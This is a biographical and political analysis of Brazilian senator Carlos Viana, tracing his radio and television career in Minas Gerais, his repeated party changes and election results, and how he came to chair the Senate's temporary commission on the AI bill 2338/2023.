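# Carlos Viana: from broadcast journalist in Minas Gerais to senator and chair of the Senate's AI commission

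## Viana's years in radio and television, and the Senate he entered

Carlos Alberto Dias Viana (born 22 March 1963) is a Brazilian journalist and politician who has represented the state of Minas Gerais in the Federal Senate since February 2019. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired the Senate's temporary commission on artificial intelligence, the Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA), which prepared Brazil's proposed general law on AI, Bill 2338/2023. The Senate has passed the bill. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

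As of December 2026, Viana is a senator for the Social Democratic Party (PSD), and his term ends in early 2027. He stood for re-election on 4 October 2026 and finished third in a contest for two seats. After the count he posted that his term was not over and that he would keep working until its last day (quoted in Prates, 2026, *Viana fica fora do Senado*, Estado de Minas).

Viana entered the Senate after about two decades in local news. For much of that time, he was on the radio in the mornings and on television at lunchtime or in the early evening.

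### From Rede Minas to Record Minas

Most accounts of those two decades are encyclopedia biographies, short press profiles of the candidate and Viana's own speeches, and it is hard to tell how much they draw on one another. *Análise descritiva e histórica do telejornal regional “Balanço Geral”, da Tv Record* (Maia, 2007) differs from these because Maia, a postgraduate student, wrote it while Viana was presenting the television programme it describes, and had no election in view.

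In a Senate session on 8 February 2022, Viana said he had spent 23 years in journalism, and 37 years in private life before becoming a senator (Senado Federal, *2ª Sessão Especial*, 2022). He was 55 when he took his seat, so the 23 years must fall within the 37. Counting back from the end of 2018, he would have started work in about 1981 and become a journalist in about 1995.

Encyclopedia biographies fill part of that gap with a job at Lufthansa, the German airline. They say that at 24, around 1987, Viana became its representative for projects promoting Germany in Minas Gerais, and that during his six years in the job the Belo Horizonte office became one of the most profitable in Brazil. The only reference for this is the website of the magazine Vox Objetiva as it stood in January 2010. The dates agree with Viana's own count, and he later wrote an aviation column for a newspaper, but neither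 fact independently confirms the account, and the claim about profits reads like a line from a CV.

A teaching post is even harder to confirm. The subheading of *Carlos Viana ao Senado* (Moyen, 2026), a candidate profile in Estado de Minas, calls him a "journalist and professor", but "professor" in Portuguese can mean any kind of teacher, and the article names no school, subject or year. The encyclopedia biographies mention only his own studies, a degree in journalism and a postgraduate course in strategic marketing at the Federal University of Minas Gerais.

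Viana started in television as a reporter. The biographies list three employers: Rede Minas, the state's public broadcaster; TV Globo Minas, the local station of the country's largest network; and Rede Bahia, Globo's affiliate in Bahia. They give no dates, except that he was back in Minas in 1999, so by his own count these jobs lasted about four years in total. Moyen's list of employers includes Rede Minas but neither of the Globo stations.

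From 1999 he worked at TV Alterosa in Belo Horizonte, the state capital. The station carries SBT network programmes and belongs to the media group Diários Associados, according to Wikipedia's *TV Alterosa*. Viana was a reporter and then presenter on its newscast, Jornal da Alterosa, and also its assistant editor. On 16 June 2004 the station launched Alterosa Urgente, a programme of short updates on city news, with Viana as presenter and editor. He left that October for Cliffside Park, New Jersey, to be editor-in-chief of National – The Brazilian Newspaper.

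By 2007 he was back in Belo Horizonte with two jobs. Rádio Itatiaia, the state's leading radio station, hired him for the city news programme Plantão da Cidade. At Record Minas, the local station of the Record network, he presented the breakfast show MG no Ar until June 2007, when, according to Maia, the management swapped presenters and gave him the lunchtime programme Balanço Geral. Later biographies leave out MG no Ar and say that Viana directed Balanço Geral for almost a year. Maia is the better authority, having described the newsroom in detail at the time. He names Luiz Felipe Junqueira as the director and notes that Viana took no part in producing the programme, though he kept sending in story ideas from his morning shift at Itatiaia.

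Viana left Record in 2008 and went back to Alterosa Urgente for three months. Some months later he returned to Record Minas to present MG Record, the early-evening newscast, and stayed until June 2018. According to the biographies, he was on the radio programme Plantão da Cidade until 15 December 2018, more than two months after he had won a Senate seat. Brazil's elections law bars stations, from 30 June of an election year, from airing programmes presented by prospective candidates, which accounts for his June exit from television. The December date for radio makes sense only if he returned to the air after the vote, or if it marks the end of a contract.

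### What police and city news gives a candidate

Balanço Geral was a rougher programme before Viana arrived. Record brought the name and format from Bahia and launched the Minas version in January 2005. It featured crime stories, cash prizes by telephone, and viewers who came to the studio for DNA tests or to ask for a job or medical treatment. Maia reports that the prizes and studio appeals stopped when Viana took over. The programme still covered crime and opened each edition with a striking picture from the morning's police news, but it put more weight on reporting and advice.

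The advice took up the first block. Viana read out viewers' questions, with each viewer's name and neighbourhood or town, and specialists in fields such as labour law, pension law, consumer law, nutrition and dentistry answered them live. In a regular item called Fala Cidadão ("speak, citizen"), reporters went to a square in the centre of Belo Horizonte and recorded complaints about buses, clinics, schools and city hall. Producers told Maia that they chose the square because poorer people, like the programme's viewers, passed through it.

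For a future candidate, the programme's staging mattered as much as its subjects. Presenters on rival newscasts mostly sat behind a desk and kept their opinions to themselves. Viana stood, walked about the studio and commented after every recorded report. The reporters began each report by greeting him by name. At lunchtime, the audience therefore heard his name and views repeatedly in connection with other people's grievances, and he had no budget to defend or promises to keep. The programme hardly touched on party politics, and Maia complained that it neglected the state legislature.

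The size of the audience is less certain. Maia, using the station's own figures, gives an average of about 6 audience points, or 6% of homes with television in the measured area, with occasional spells in second place. This was a respectable regional audience, though far from a dominant one. It grew later, while Viana was presenting the evening news. According to the encyclopedia entry *Record Minas*, the station's audience peaked at 7.34 points in January 2011, and its news operation led the ratings in 2016, two years before Viana ran for the Senate.

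Radio probably did more for a statewide candidate, because it reached further. On 25 August 2022 the Senate held a session for Itatiaia's seventieth anniversary, with Viana among the sponsors. The station's president said it reached more than 700 of the 853 municipalities in Minas Gerais, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, said nearly 2 million people had listened by radio that January (Senado Federal, *86ª Sessão Especial*, 2022). João Vítor Xavier, the station's vice-president, said that when the power fails in a town, people ring Itatiaia before they ring the electricity company. These speeches were made to celebrate the station, and the figures date from more than three years after Viana left, when new owners had pushed it hard into digital media. But there is also evidence of attachment to the station from outside the session. Pessoa, Prata and Campelo (2021) describe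 its sale as causing a stir among listeners, staff, researchers and advertisers.

Pacheco, the senator who later introduced the AI bill, also recalled listening to Viana in the mornings. He had wanted to be a radio presenter himself and at 18 asked Itatiaia for a job, but the manager never called back.

These figures show that Viana reached a large audience daily for more than ten years, exposure that a newcomer would otherwise have to buy, though they don't measure votes. Others in broadcasting also held political office. Xavier was a state deputy as well as a radio executive, and Álvaro Damião, who interviewed football fans in the street for Balanço Geral in 2007, became mayor of Belo Horizonte in 2025. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because presenters who ran and lost are easily forgotten. Still, Viana's broadcasting career very likely contributed to the 2018 result.

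In the February 2022 session, held for the Senate's own radio station and news agency, Viana still described himself as a journalist by profession who was a politician for the time being. He distinguished state information, which exists to praise a government, from public information, which puts the citizen who pays for it first. He counted the Senate's outlets as public information and argued that they could not be slanted because the Senate itself contains every current of opinion. That is generous to them, since a politically mixed chamber can still have a biased news service. He also claimed that, because of the outlets' work, no bill could be debated or passed without society knowing about it.

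### Birthplace and early party membership

Sources disagree about where Viana was born. Senado Federal's *Carlos Viana*, the Senate's own profile page, gives his birthplace as Braúnas, a small municipality in the east of Minas Gerais, while Moyen gives it as Belo Horizonte. The Senate page is more reliable on this point. An older version, also titled *Carlos Viana* and dating from when he led the party Podemos in the Senate, lists the same birthplace, so the entry survived at least one revision that changed his party, and his office has had years to correct a mistake. A profile writer could easily give Belo Horizonte in error because Viana became well known there.

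Sources also disagree about when Viana entered politics. Moyen dates this to the 2018 Senate election. The encyclopedia biographies list him as a member of the Social Christian Party from 2003 to 2009 and the Party of National Mobilization from 2009 to 2018, before he joined the Humanist Party of Solidarity (PHS) in April 2018 to run for the Senate. The first two memberships appear only in a summary box, without a reference, and the main text starts his party history with the PHS.

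Both versions could be true. Many Brazilians join a party and never run for office, and the law requires candidates to have been members for six months before the vote, which is why so many of them sign up in April of an election year. But if the summary box is right, Viana belonged to one party or another for nearly all the years he presented the news, including his time in New Jersey. That would matter for a newsreader, but an unreferenced line in a box is weak evidence for it. His political career can safely be dated from 2018, but a party registration record is needed to confirm the memberships from 2003.

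### The Senate, its committees and the AI bill

Viana joined the Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress, in 2019. It has 81 members, three from each of the 26 states and the Federal District, regardless of population. Senators serve eight years, twice as long as deputies. Elections are held every four years and alternate between one and two seats per state. Minas Gerais elected two senators in 2018, one in 2022 and two in 2026. In a two-seat year, each voter picks two different candidates (Prates, 2026, *Senado em Minas busca por feitos inéditos*), and the two with the most votes win, with no second round. Percentages are shares of all votes rather than of voters, so they look low compared with those in single-seat contests.

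Much of the work on a bill happens in committee. Permanent committees each have a subject and continue from one legislature to the next. The one for science and technology (CCT, or the science committee) would be a natural choice to consider an AI bill first. The Senate can also set up a temporary committee for a single task, as it did with the AI commission. A temporary committee dissolves when it has finished or run out of time. Committees of inquiry are temporary too, but they investigate rather than legislate. They can be joint bodies of both houses, like the 2025–2026 inquiry into unlawful deductions from pensions (the INSS inquiry), which Viana also chaired.

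The chair and the rapporteur matter most in a committee. The chair sets the agenda, runs the meetings, decides when to vote and can choose which experts get a hearing, so he or she can speed a bill up or slow it down. The rapporteur studies the bill and the proposed amendments, then writes the report and the text on which the members vote. Viana was the AI commission's chair, not its rapporteur, so an article of the Bill is evidence of his opinions only if he argued for it.

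The Senate asked a Commission of Jurists for a proposal on regulating AI, and the commission delivered its report in December 2022. Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, based on that report, the following year. Because the bill began in the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies reviews it, and any changes the deputies make go back to the senators. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week and wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still drafting his report on the bill. By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill, Senado Notícias reported.

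## Election results and party changes, 2018 to 2026

Viana has run for office four times, each time for a different party. He won a Senate seat in 2018, then lost the races for governor of Minas Gerais in 2022 and mayor of Belo Horizonte in 2024, and his bid for re-election to the Senate in 2026. Over the same years he changed party five times.

| Election | Party | Votes | Share | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
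| Senate, October 2018 (two seats) | PHS | about 3.57 million | 20.2% | 2nd, elected |
| Governor, October 2022 | Liberal Party | about 784,000 | 7.2% | 3rd |
| Mayor of Belo Horizonte, October 2024 | Podemos | about 12,700 | 1.0% | 7th |
| Senate, October 2026 (two seats) | PSD | about 3.55 million, with 99% counted | 17.46% | 3rd |

Each voter chose two senators in 2018 and 2026, so the two Senate percentages can be compared with each other but not with the other two. If everyone used both votes, a candidate chosen by every voter would get 50%. Viana's 20.2% in 2018 therefore means that up to about 40% of the people who voted for a senator chose him, and his 17.46% in 2026 means up to about 35%. The true figures are lower because some people leave the second choice blank. Each person had one vote for governor, so Viana's 7.2% was his share of the people who cast a valid vote.

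Vote totals are a better guide across different offices because each voter can vote for a candidate only once. About 3.57 million people in Minas Gerais voted for Viana in 2018, and fewer than 800,000 did in 2022. This comparison still slightly overstates his Senate support, because voters could give their second Senate vote to a candidate who was not their first choice.

In 2026 Viana lost with almost the same number of votes that had elected him in 2018, while the total number of valid votes had grown from under 18 million to more than 20 million.

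### Why a senator can change party and keep the seat

Federal deputies who leave the party that elected them can lose their seats. The main exception is a window before a general election that lasts about a month and in 2026 closed on 3 April, according to Correio Braziliense's *Corrida para trocar de partido, de olho nas urnas* (2026).

The penalty for changing parties stems from how deputies are elected. Parties win seats in the Chamber in proportion to their total vote, and their candidates with the most votes fill them, so many deputies owe their seats partly to votes for their colleagues. Senators are elected on their own votes. In 2015 the Supreme Federal Court held that the penalty does not apply to senators, governors, mayors or presidents, because unseating them would override the voters' choice of a person.

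Viana could therefore change party at any time during his term. But candidates must belong to their party for at least six months before an election, so he had to settle on one by early April of any year in which he wanted to run.

### From the PHS to the PSD and the MDB

Viana joined the PHS in April 2018 and announced that he would run for the Senate. He finished second, fewer than 50,000 votes behind Rodrigo Pacheco, who received 20.5%. Dinis Pinheiro, a former president of the state legislature, came third with 18.4%. Dilma Rousseff, the former president of Brazil, had led the polls but finished fourth with 15.4%.

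The PHS was a small party that missed the national threshold for public money and free airtime, and Podemos absorbed it in 2019. Viana announced in December 2018 that he would move to the PSD and formally joined in February 2019. Anyone elected for the PHS had good reason to leave, so little can be inferred about him from this change. Alexandre Kalil, then mayor of Belo Horizonte, also went from the PHS to the PSD.

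Viana wanted to be governor, but by late 2021 Kalil, the mayor, was the PSD's obvious candidate. In December Viana moved to the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB), a large centrist party, and launched his own bid. He left the party less than four months later.

### Bolsonaro's candidate for governor

On 1 April 2022, a day before the deadline for candidates, Viana joined the Liberal Party. The news site Congresso em Foco reported that month that he did so to follow President Jair Bolsonaro, who wanted a campaign platform in the state with the second-largest electorate. Within days, Bolsonaro invited Viana to be the government's leader in the Senate, a role that involves speaking for the president in the chamber and gathering votes for the president's bills.

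The post had been empty for almost four months. Fernando Bezerra Coelho, the previous leader, had resigned after losing a contest for a seat on the federal audit court, in which he received seven votes. Before choosing Viana, Bolsonaro had offered the job to Alexandre Silveira, a PSD senator for Minas Gerais, who turned it down. Viana had been one of the government's deputy leaders since 2020, when he still belonged to the PSD. Congresso em Foco expected him to serve as leader only until the campaign began in mid-July.

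Bolsonaro's support for Viana's campaign was conditional, because he would have preferred an alliance with Governor Romeu Zema of the New Party (Novo), who was seeking re-election and was much stronger in the polls. Congresso em Foco reported in August that Viana would have withdrawn if Zema had agreed. Zema kept his distance because the president was unpopular in the state, and officially supported Novo's own presidential candidate. Bolsonaro did not confirm that Viana would run until 2 August, at a meeting in the presidential palace.

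Viana said that those present had decided to keep his candidacy after considering the situation in Minas Gerais and how to secure Bolsonaro's re-election. He said the aim was to show what the government had done for the state and to present plans for its future. He announced a coalition with União Brasil, Republicanos and the Social Christian Party, whose deputy Cleitinho would run for the Senate on the same ticket.

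According to Congresso em Foco, Bolsonaro's circle knew that Viana was polling badly but hoped that another candidate on the right would force Governor Zema into a runoff, where he might need Bolsonaro's help. Kalil, the main challenger, had the support of former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and a running mate from Lula's Workers' Party.

The plan failed. Zema won in the first round with 56.2% of the vote, ahead of Kalil with 35.1% and Viana with 7.2%. Two days later Zema endorsed President Bolsonaro for the presidential runoff, giving him the ally he had wanted without any help from Viana's candidacy.

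Bolsonaro, who backed Viana, received about 5.2 million votes in Minas Gerais in the presidential election the same day, 43.6% of the valid votes. Even if all of Viana's voters also voted for Bolsonaro, they made up only about 15% of Bolsonaro's voters in the state. Most of the rest must have voted for Zema, since the other right-wing candidates for governor received too few votes to account for them. Conservative voters were clearly willing to support others on Viana's ticket, since Cleitinho won the Senate seat with about 41% of the vote, but for governor they already had an incumbent they liked. Viana could probably have done little about that, and it can't have helped that Bolsonaro had spent months courting Zema.

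### Podemos and the race for mayor

Viana left the Liberal Party for Podemos on 1 February 2023, hours before the Senate elected its president. The Liberal Party was running Rogério Marinho, a former Bolsonaro minister, against Pacheco, who won a second term by 49 votes to 32. Viana had joined the party ten months earlier to follow Bolsonaro, who was then president but had since lost office. The move also affected his committee posts.

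In 2024 he ran for mayor of Belo Horizonte, where he had presented the news for years. He received about 12,700 votes and finished seventh of ten candidates. Other candidates shared his likely advantages, a broadcasting career and conservative politics. Mauro Tramonte, who had also presented Balanço Geral on Record Minas, came third with 15.2%. Bruno Engler, Bolsonaro's candidate, led the first round with 34.4% but lost the runoff.

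This is by far the worst result of Viana's career, and it weakens any claim that he has a large personal following. A voter choosing two senators can easily give one vote to a familiar name. Here voters had only one vote, and the field included another television presenter and a candidate endorsed by Bolsonaro. Very few voters in the capital chose Viana.

### Back to the PSD

By the spring of 2026, the PSD in Minas Gerais had changed considerably since Viana left it. In October 2025 it was preparing to take in Mateus Simões, Zema's deputy governor, as its candidate for governor. Correio Braziliense's *PSD age em MG contra Planalto* (2025) describes this as an attempt to keep the party out of Lula's camp. Pacheco, the PSD senator whom Lula wanted to run for governor, left for the Brazilian Socialist Party on 1 April 2026 (Gallo, *Pacheco ingressa no PSB e movimenta xadrez em Minas*, 2026).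 He later decided to retire from politics instead of running.

Viana rejoined the PSD at about the same time, though the exact day is uncertain. Senado Federal (2026) still lists him under Podemos in its entry for a leave request that the Senate's directors approved on 8 April. That label was probably out of date, because he had to be a PSD member by 4 April to run for the party on 4 October. His profile page listed the PSD by June.

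The return allied Viana with a former opponent. In 2022 he had run against Zema and Zema's running mate, Simões, who was now governor and had Viana on his ticket. The PSD convention confirmed Viana's candidacy on 2 August, and he said that day that it had never been under threat, according to Augusto (2026), in *Viana diz que sua candidatura na chapa de Simões nunca esteve ameaçada*. His denial suggests there had been talk that it was.

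The PSD's candidate for president was Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor of Goiás. Viana appeared with him before the official campaign and hosted some of his events in the interior of Minas Gerais. Peixoto (2026) reported in *Viana deixa Caiado e sinaliza apoio a Flávio Bolsonaro*, for the news site O Fator, that by 24 September Viana had switched his support to Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's eldest son and the Liberal Party's candidate. Viana's allies told Peixoto that Flávio Bolsonaro was the only candidate with a real chance against Lula. A poll by the firm Quaest had Lula on 37% and Flávio Bolsonaro on 33%.

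Viana gave a more combative reason in a video on 27 September, a week before the vote. He cited the Bible's preference for hot or cold over lukewarm and said he supported Flávio Bolsonaro in the first round "to sweep the left out of our country for good". Macia (2026), in *Carlos Viana declara apoio a Flávio mesmo filiado ao PSD de Caiado*, also reports that Viana wanted to become president of the Senate and promised to put the impeachment of Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, on the agenda on his first day. The right cared so much about these races because only the Senate can remove a justice.

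Viana's endorsement of Flávio Bolsonaro was less rebellious than it looks, because the PSD had already agreed that Simões, its candidate for governor, could also pass over Caiado and support Zema, the New Party's presidential candidate. The endorsement could also win Viana votes. The Liberal Party had only one Senate candidate in the state, Deputy Domingos Sávio, so Bolsonaro loyalists had a second Senate vote to cast for someone else. Neither Viana nor his allies gave this as the reason, but it fits the timing better than Flávio Bolsonaro's lead over Caiado, which was not new.

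### The 2026 result

In the final count, Sávio had 24.21% of the vote, Marília Campos of the Workers' Party had 19.44% and Viana had 17.46%, according to Peixoto (2026) in *Senado*. The second seat went to Campos, a former mayor of Contagem, a large city next to Belo Horizonte. She led Viana by about 395,000 votes with 99% of ballot boxes counted.

An official report published on election night, Senado Notícias' *Minas Gerais elege Domingos Sávio e Marília Campos para o Senado* (2026), gives the wrong vote total for Sávio, who finished first. It credits him with 2,312,581 votes, or 24.3%, and Campos with 3,925,065 votes, or 19.3%, but the larger share can't belong to the smaller total. The percentages match the later returns and imply about 4.9 million votes for Sávio, the figure in the press reports.

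The right had enough votes for both seats but split them among too many candidates. Marcelo Aro of the Progressives (PP) took 11.63%, and Marco Antônio Superman of the New Party took 9.24%. Together with Sávio and Viana, they had more than 62% of the vote, while Campos and Áurea Carolina of the left-wing PSOL had about 32%. Party labels are a rough guide to what voters wanted, and some of Aro's supporters may have preferred Campos to Viana. Still, Viana needed only two more points, and Aro and Superman had more than 20% between them.

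Advertising time may have played some part, though Aro had the most and finished fifth. The state electoral court's *Distribuição de Tempo de Inserção* (TRE-MG, 2026) gave the PSD 1 minute 24 seconds for its Senate spots, the Liberal Party 3 minutes 1 second, and the federation that includes Aro's party 3 minutes 11 seconds. The MDB had almost as much time as the PSD, but its two candidates together took less than half of one percent of the vote.

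No senator for Minas Gerais had won two terms in a row since Itamar Franco in 1982, as Prates noted before the vote. The state's whole Senate delegation will change in 2027 because Viana lost, Pacheco is retiring and Cleitinho won his own race (Chiodi, 2026, *Minas terá Senado renovado em 2027 após derrota de Viana*). The new senators take office on 1 February.

In his concession post, Viana said he had come very close. He congratulated Sávio, said the right in Minas Gerais had a voice in the Senate, and predicted Flávio Bolsonaro would be the next president (Prates quotes the post in full). He did not mention Campos or anyone from the PSD.

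### Conviction or opportunism

A sympathetic explanation of Viana's party changes is that he has always been a conservative and joined whichever party would let him run. Critics could say instead that he joined whichever party was useful to him at the time. There is some evidence for both views.

Every party Viana has joined since 2018 belongs to the centre or the right. He worked for Bolsonaro's government for more than a year before joining Bolsonaro's party, and in 2026 he supported Bolsonaro's son without belonging to it. He did not move to a party of the left when Lula returned to power in 2023, although doing so might have benefited him. He also had a practical reason to leave the PSD in 2021 that required no change of opinion, since Kalil stood in his way.

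Viana's departure from the Liberal Party is harder to reconcile with loyalty. He joined when the president could offer him a Senate post and a candidacy, and left a month after the president's term ended. His own allies say his switch from Caiado to Flávio Bolsonaro also followed the polls. Caiado is a conservative too, so the switch can't have been a matter of left and right. It shows that Viana would drop a party colleague he had campaigned with when another candidate looked more likely to win.

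Three of the six times that Viana joined a party, in 2018, 2022 and 2026, fell at or near the legal deadline for candidates. This timing does not show whether he acted from principle or cynicism, since any politician in need of a ticket would have moved then. Viana changed party more often than most, but such moves were common. DIAP's *104 parlamentares mudam de partido na janela partidária de 2026*, a count by a trade-union body that monitors Congress, found that most of the switching took place on the right and centre-right. It attributes the moves to a search for campaign money or for useful alliances with candidates for governor and president. The Brazilian Report's *High-profile party switch puts Brazil's biggest battleground in play* says of Pacheco's move that party loyalty in Brazil often has less to do with conviction than with timing.

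The other three party changes are more informative because no deadline forced them. The collapse of the PHS explains the 2018 change, and Kalil's candidacy explains the one in 2021. The February 2023 change is the best single piece of evidence for opportunism, but a quarrel inside the party or a disagreement over the Senate presidency could also explain it.

Election returns can't settle the question either. Viana received nearly the same number of votes in 2018 and 2026, which suggests that changing parties did him little harm with voters, though different people may have voted for him. His defeats in 2022 and 2024 don't rule out opportunism, since a calculated move can still fail. Most likely, his politics ruled out parties on the left, and his career prospects largely determined his choice among the others. Letters, party minutes or testimony from the people who negotiated with him could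 change that judgement.

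## How Viana came to chair the AI commission

When the AI commission first met in August 2023, Viana had been a senator for four and a half years. He already chaired the science committee, but his best-known committee work was about a mining disaster.

| Committee | Viana's role | Period | Its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumadinho inquiry | Rapporteur | 2019 | Investigated a dam collapse; approved his report, with changes, on 2 July 2019 |
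| Science committee | Chair | 2023–2024 term | Permanent committee for science, technology and communications |
| AI commission | Chair | From August 2023 | Prepared the Senate's text of Bill 2338/2023 |
| INSS inquiry | Chair | August 2025 to March 2026 | Investigated unlawful deductions from pensions |

### The Brumadinho inquiry

On 25 January 2019, a week before Viana took his seat, a dam collapsed at a mine owned by Vale in Brumadinho, Minas Gerais. Viana and Otto Alencar, a PSD senator for Bahia, asked for a Senate inquiry. Davi Alcolumbre, then president of the Senate, read their request to the chamber on 12 February. By then firefighters had counted at least 165 dead and 155 missing, according to Congresso em Foco's *Alcolumbre lê em plenário pedido de CPI do Senado para investigar tragédia*.

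Some members of the Chamber of Deputies wanted a joint inquiry and accused Viana of obstructing it. In Congresso em Foco's *Deputados acusam senador mineiro de criar obstáculo às investigações sobre Brumadinho*, they said he was using the two houses' different procedures as a pretext because he feared losing the chair if the inquiry became joint. Deputy Júlio Delgado said the Senate inquiry already smelled of pizza, Brazilian slang for an investigation that ends without consequences.

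The chair went to Senator Rose de Freitas, and Viana became rapporteur and wrote the report. His draft recommended charges of negligent homicide, but he toughened this at the urging of Senator Jorge Kajuru, according to O Eco's *CPI de Brumadinho recomenda indiciamento de 14 pessoas por homicídio*. The final version recommended charging 14 people with homicide for knowingly accepting the risk of deaths, and bringing environmental charges against Vale and its German auditor, TÜV SÜD. An inquiry can't prosecute, so these were recommendations to prosecutors. Viana also proposed raising the maximum environmental fine from R$50 million to R$1 billion, Congresso em Foco reported.

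Viana gained experience from the inquiry in drafting a contentious text and getting a committee to approve it. That work was closer to the rapporteur's job on the AI commission than to the chair's, and it had nothing to do with technology. The cross-party groups he joined were not about technology either. Senado Federal lists groups on energy, railways, motorcycle taxis, racism and the family, and friendship groups with countries including China, Israel and Morocco. Correio Braziliense's *Viana promete voltar mais forte* (2025) names regional development and tourism in Minas Gerais as the themes of his term.

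### Podemos and the division of committee chairs

Viana's move from the Liberal Party to Podemos on 1 February 2023 put him in a position to chair a committee, but it did not openly align him with Pacheco. Podemos had its own candidate for president of the Senate, Eduardo Girão, who was on the official list with Pacheco and the Liberal Party's candidate, Marinho (Senado Federal). All 81 votes went to Pacheco and Marinho. The ballot was secret, so Viana's vote is unknown.

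Podemos had not formally endorsed Pacheco by the day before the vote, according to Congresso em Foco's *Posição do União Brasil e traições determinarão recondução de Pacheco*. *O Brasil precisa mesmo de pacificação*, an article printed alongside Felice and Medeiros (2023), placed the party in the group that Pacheco's victory had weakened. Viana's interest in Podemos predated the contest. In August 2019 its Senate leader, Álvaro Dias, called his arrival almost certain (Congresso em Foco's *Podemos ganha força no Senado*).

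The Liberal Party's defeat shut it out of Senate leadership posts within weeks. It had 13 senators but won no place on the Senate's governing board on 2 February, as Congresso em Foco's *PL fica fora da Mesa Diretora do Senado. Veja nova composição* (2023) reported. In March it received none of the 14 permanent committee chairs.

Parties in the Senate form blocs, and larger blocs get more committee seats. Correio Braziliense's *Oposição fica sem comissões no Senado* (2023) gives the size of each bloc and the number of chairs each party received. The third column below is a calculation of how many chairs each bloc would have received if they had been allocated in proportion to its share of the 81 senators.

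| Bloc | Senators | Proportional share of 14 chairs | Chairs received |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDB, União Brasil, Podemos and three other parties | 30 | 5.2 | 7 |
| PSD, Workers' Party and Brazilian Socialist Party | 28 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Liberal Party, Progressives, Republicanos and New Party | 23 | 4.0 | 0 |

Marinho protested that the majority had ignored the constitutional rule of proportionality. His complaint is consistent with the numbers, although the Constitution requires proportionality only "as far as possible". Cid Gomes, a senator from the majority, replied that the parties of Bolsonaro's old coalition had not tried to reach a deal.

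Podemos received one chair. Correio Braziliense says that Pacheco gave chairs only to parties that had supported his re-election, which is hard to reconcile with Girão's candidacy. Podemos may have reached an agreement with the majority after the vote or benefited from belonging to the largest bloc.

Viana would almost certainly not have chaired a permanent committee that year if he had stayed in the Liberal Party. The timing of his move therefore looks shrewd, but there is no direct evidence that anyone promised him a chair for switching parties.

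### The science committee

The science committee elected Viana on 8 March 2023. Oriovisto Guimarães, by then Podemos's leader in the Senate, had nominated him by letter, and no one else stood, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023).

Before the election, Marcos Pontes of the Liberal Party read out a protest. Pontes, a former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, said his bloc was entitled to four chairs and would abstain, but that this was nothing personal. The committee then elected Viana by acclamation. Later in the meeting, Pontes told Viana he could count on him "a hundred per cent".

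The post suited a former broadcaster because the committee also deals with communications, including the approval of community radio stations. Congratulating Viana, previous chair Rodrigo Cunha said that, as a communicator, Viana would know how much that work mattered.

Viana's own speech was mostly about unequal access to technology. He described a small-town school in Minas Gerais that had received ten computers from a government programme. Almost all the school's wiring was a single circuit, which also powered the fridge, the freezer and the fans. When the staff switched the computers on, a short circuit destroyed seven of them. The town hall had no money for repairs, the state government took no interest, and the federal programme had not planned for such an accident.

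He also promised to work with universities on research, encourage patents and speed up decisions on 661 pending items. He did not mention AI, although the Commission of Jurists had delivered its proposal only three months earlier. He still held the chair on 16 July 2024, when Senator Soraya Thronicke wished him luck in his campaign for mayor (Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024)).

### Request 722 and the first meeting

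Pacheco proposed the AI commission in Request 722/2023, with up to 120 days to examine the bills related to the Jurists' report and any new bills on the subject. According to *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the rapporteur's report on those bills, the commission was created on 15 August 2023. From then on, the Senate considered all its AI bills together.

The commission had 13 full members and 13 alternates, appointed the same day. Based on the blocs as they stood in March, five full members came from Viana's bloc, five from the PSD's and three from the Liberal Party's. The opposition therefore had close to its proportional share of seats, though it had not had a proportional share of committee chairs.

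The Senate's official membership list, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, shows several later substitutions, five of them between 2 and 5 December 2024. Viana, Pontes and Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator for Tocantins, kept their places throughout.

The commission first met on 16 August 2023, for 18 minutes. Pontes opened the meeting and announced that, "by agreement", the nominees were Viana for chair and himself for vice-chair. He asked whether the commission could elect them by acclamation, and nobody objected. Viana took over and said that Gomes would be rapporteur, also under an earlier agreement. The chair formally appoints the rapporteur, but the parties had evidently settled all three posts beforehand. The membership list dates the election to 17 August, but the transcript (Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023)) and the official results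 sheet (Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023)) give the 16th. Staff added to the results sheet the next day, which may explain the discrepancy.

Gomes thanked Viana for his work with Pacheco in setting up the commission. The word he used, "articulação", usually means political negotiation behind the scenes. The remark suggests that Viana had helped to organise the commission before he became its chair. It doesn't show that he had a special arrangement with Pacheco, because Gomes mentioned the governing board, other senators and Senate staff in the same sentence. Gomes also joked that the people of Belo Horizonte wanted to take Viana away from the Senate. Polls for the mayoral race looked encouraging at the time, but they proved a poor guide to the result.

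Viana was already planning the commission's first hearing. Two Google executives, senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan and vice-president Cris Turner, had agreed to appear before the science committee the following Wednesday, and Viana wanted to make this a joint session with the AI commission. He tried to submit a formal request, but officials told him that the meeting could not vote on it, so he invited everyone present instead. His other post let him offer the new commission a hearing that the science committee had already arranged. The commission's first outside speakers would come from a company that the proposed law would regulate.

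### Why Viana got the post

The transcript shows that there was an agreement, but not who negotiated it or what each side received. Any explanation of why the parties chose Viana is therefore an inference from the positions people held and what they did.

The most obvious explanation is that Viana chaired the science committee, which made him a natural choice to lead a temporary body on a technological subject. Having him in both posts made joint hearings easy. It would also have avoided a dispute with the committee, which could reasonably have expected to examine the bill itself. But this was a matter of convenience, and Pacheco and the party leaders could have picked someone else.

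The distribution of posts also points to a bargain between parties. The Liberal Party, which had received no committee chairs in March, now had both the vice-chair and the rapporteur, who would write the text. The bill's author, Pacheco, belonged to the PSD, and the chair went to a senator from neither party. Viana was in the majority's largest bloc but had been Bolsonaro's leader in the Senate a year earlier, so both sides had reason to accept him. There is no proof, however, that his past in the Liberal Party counted in his favour.

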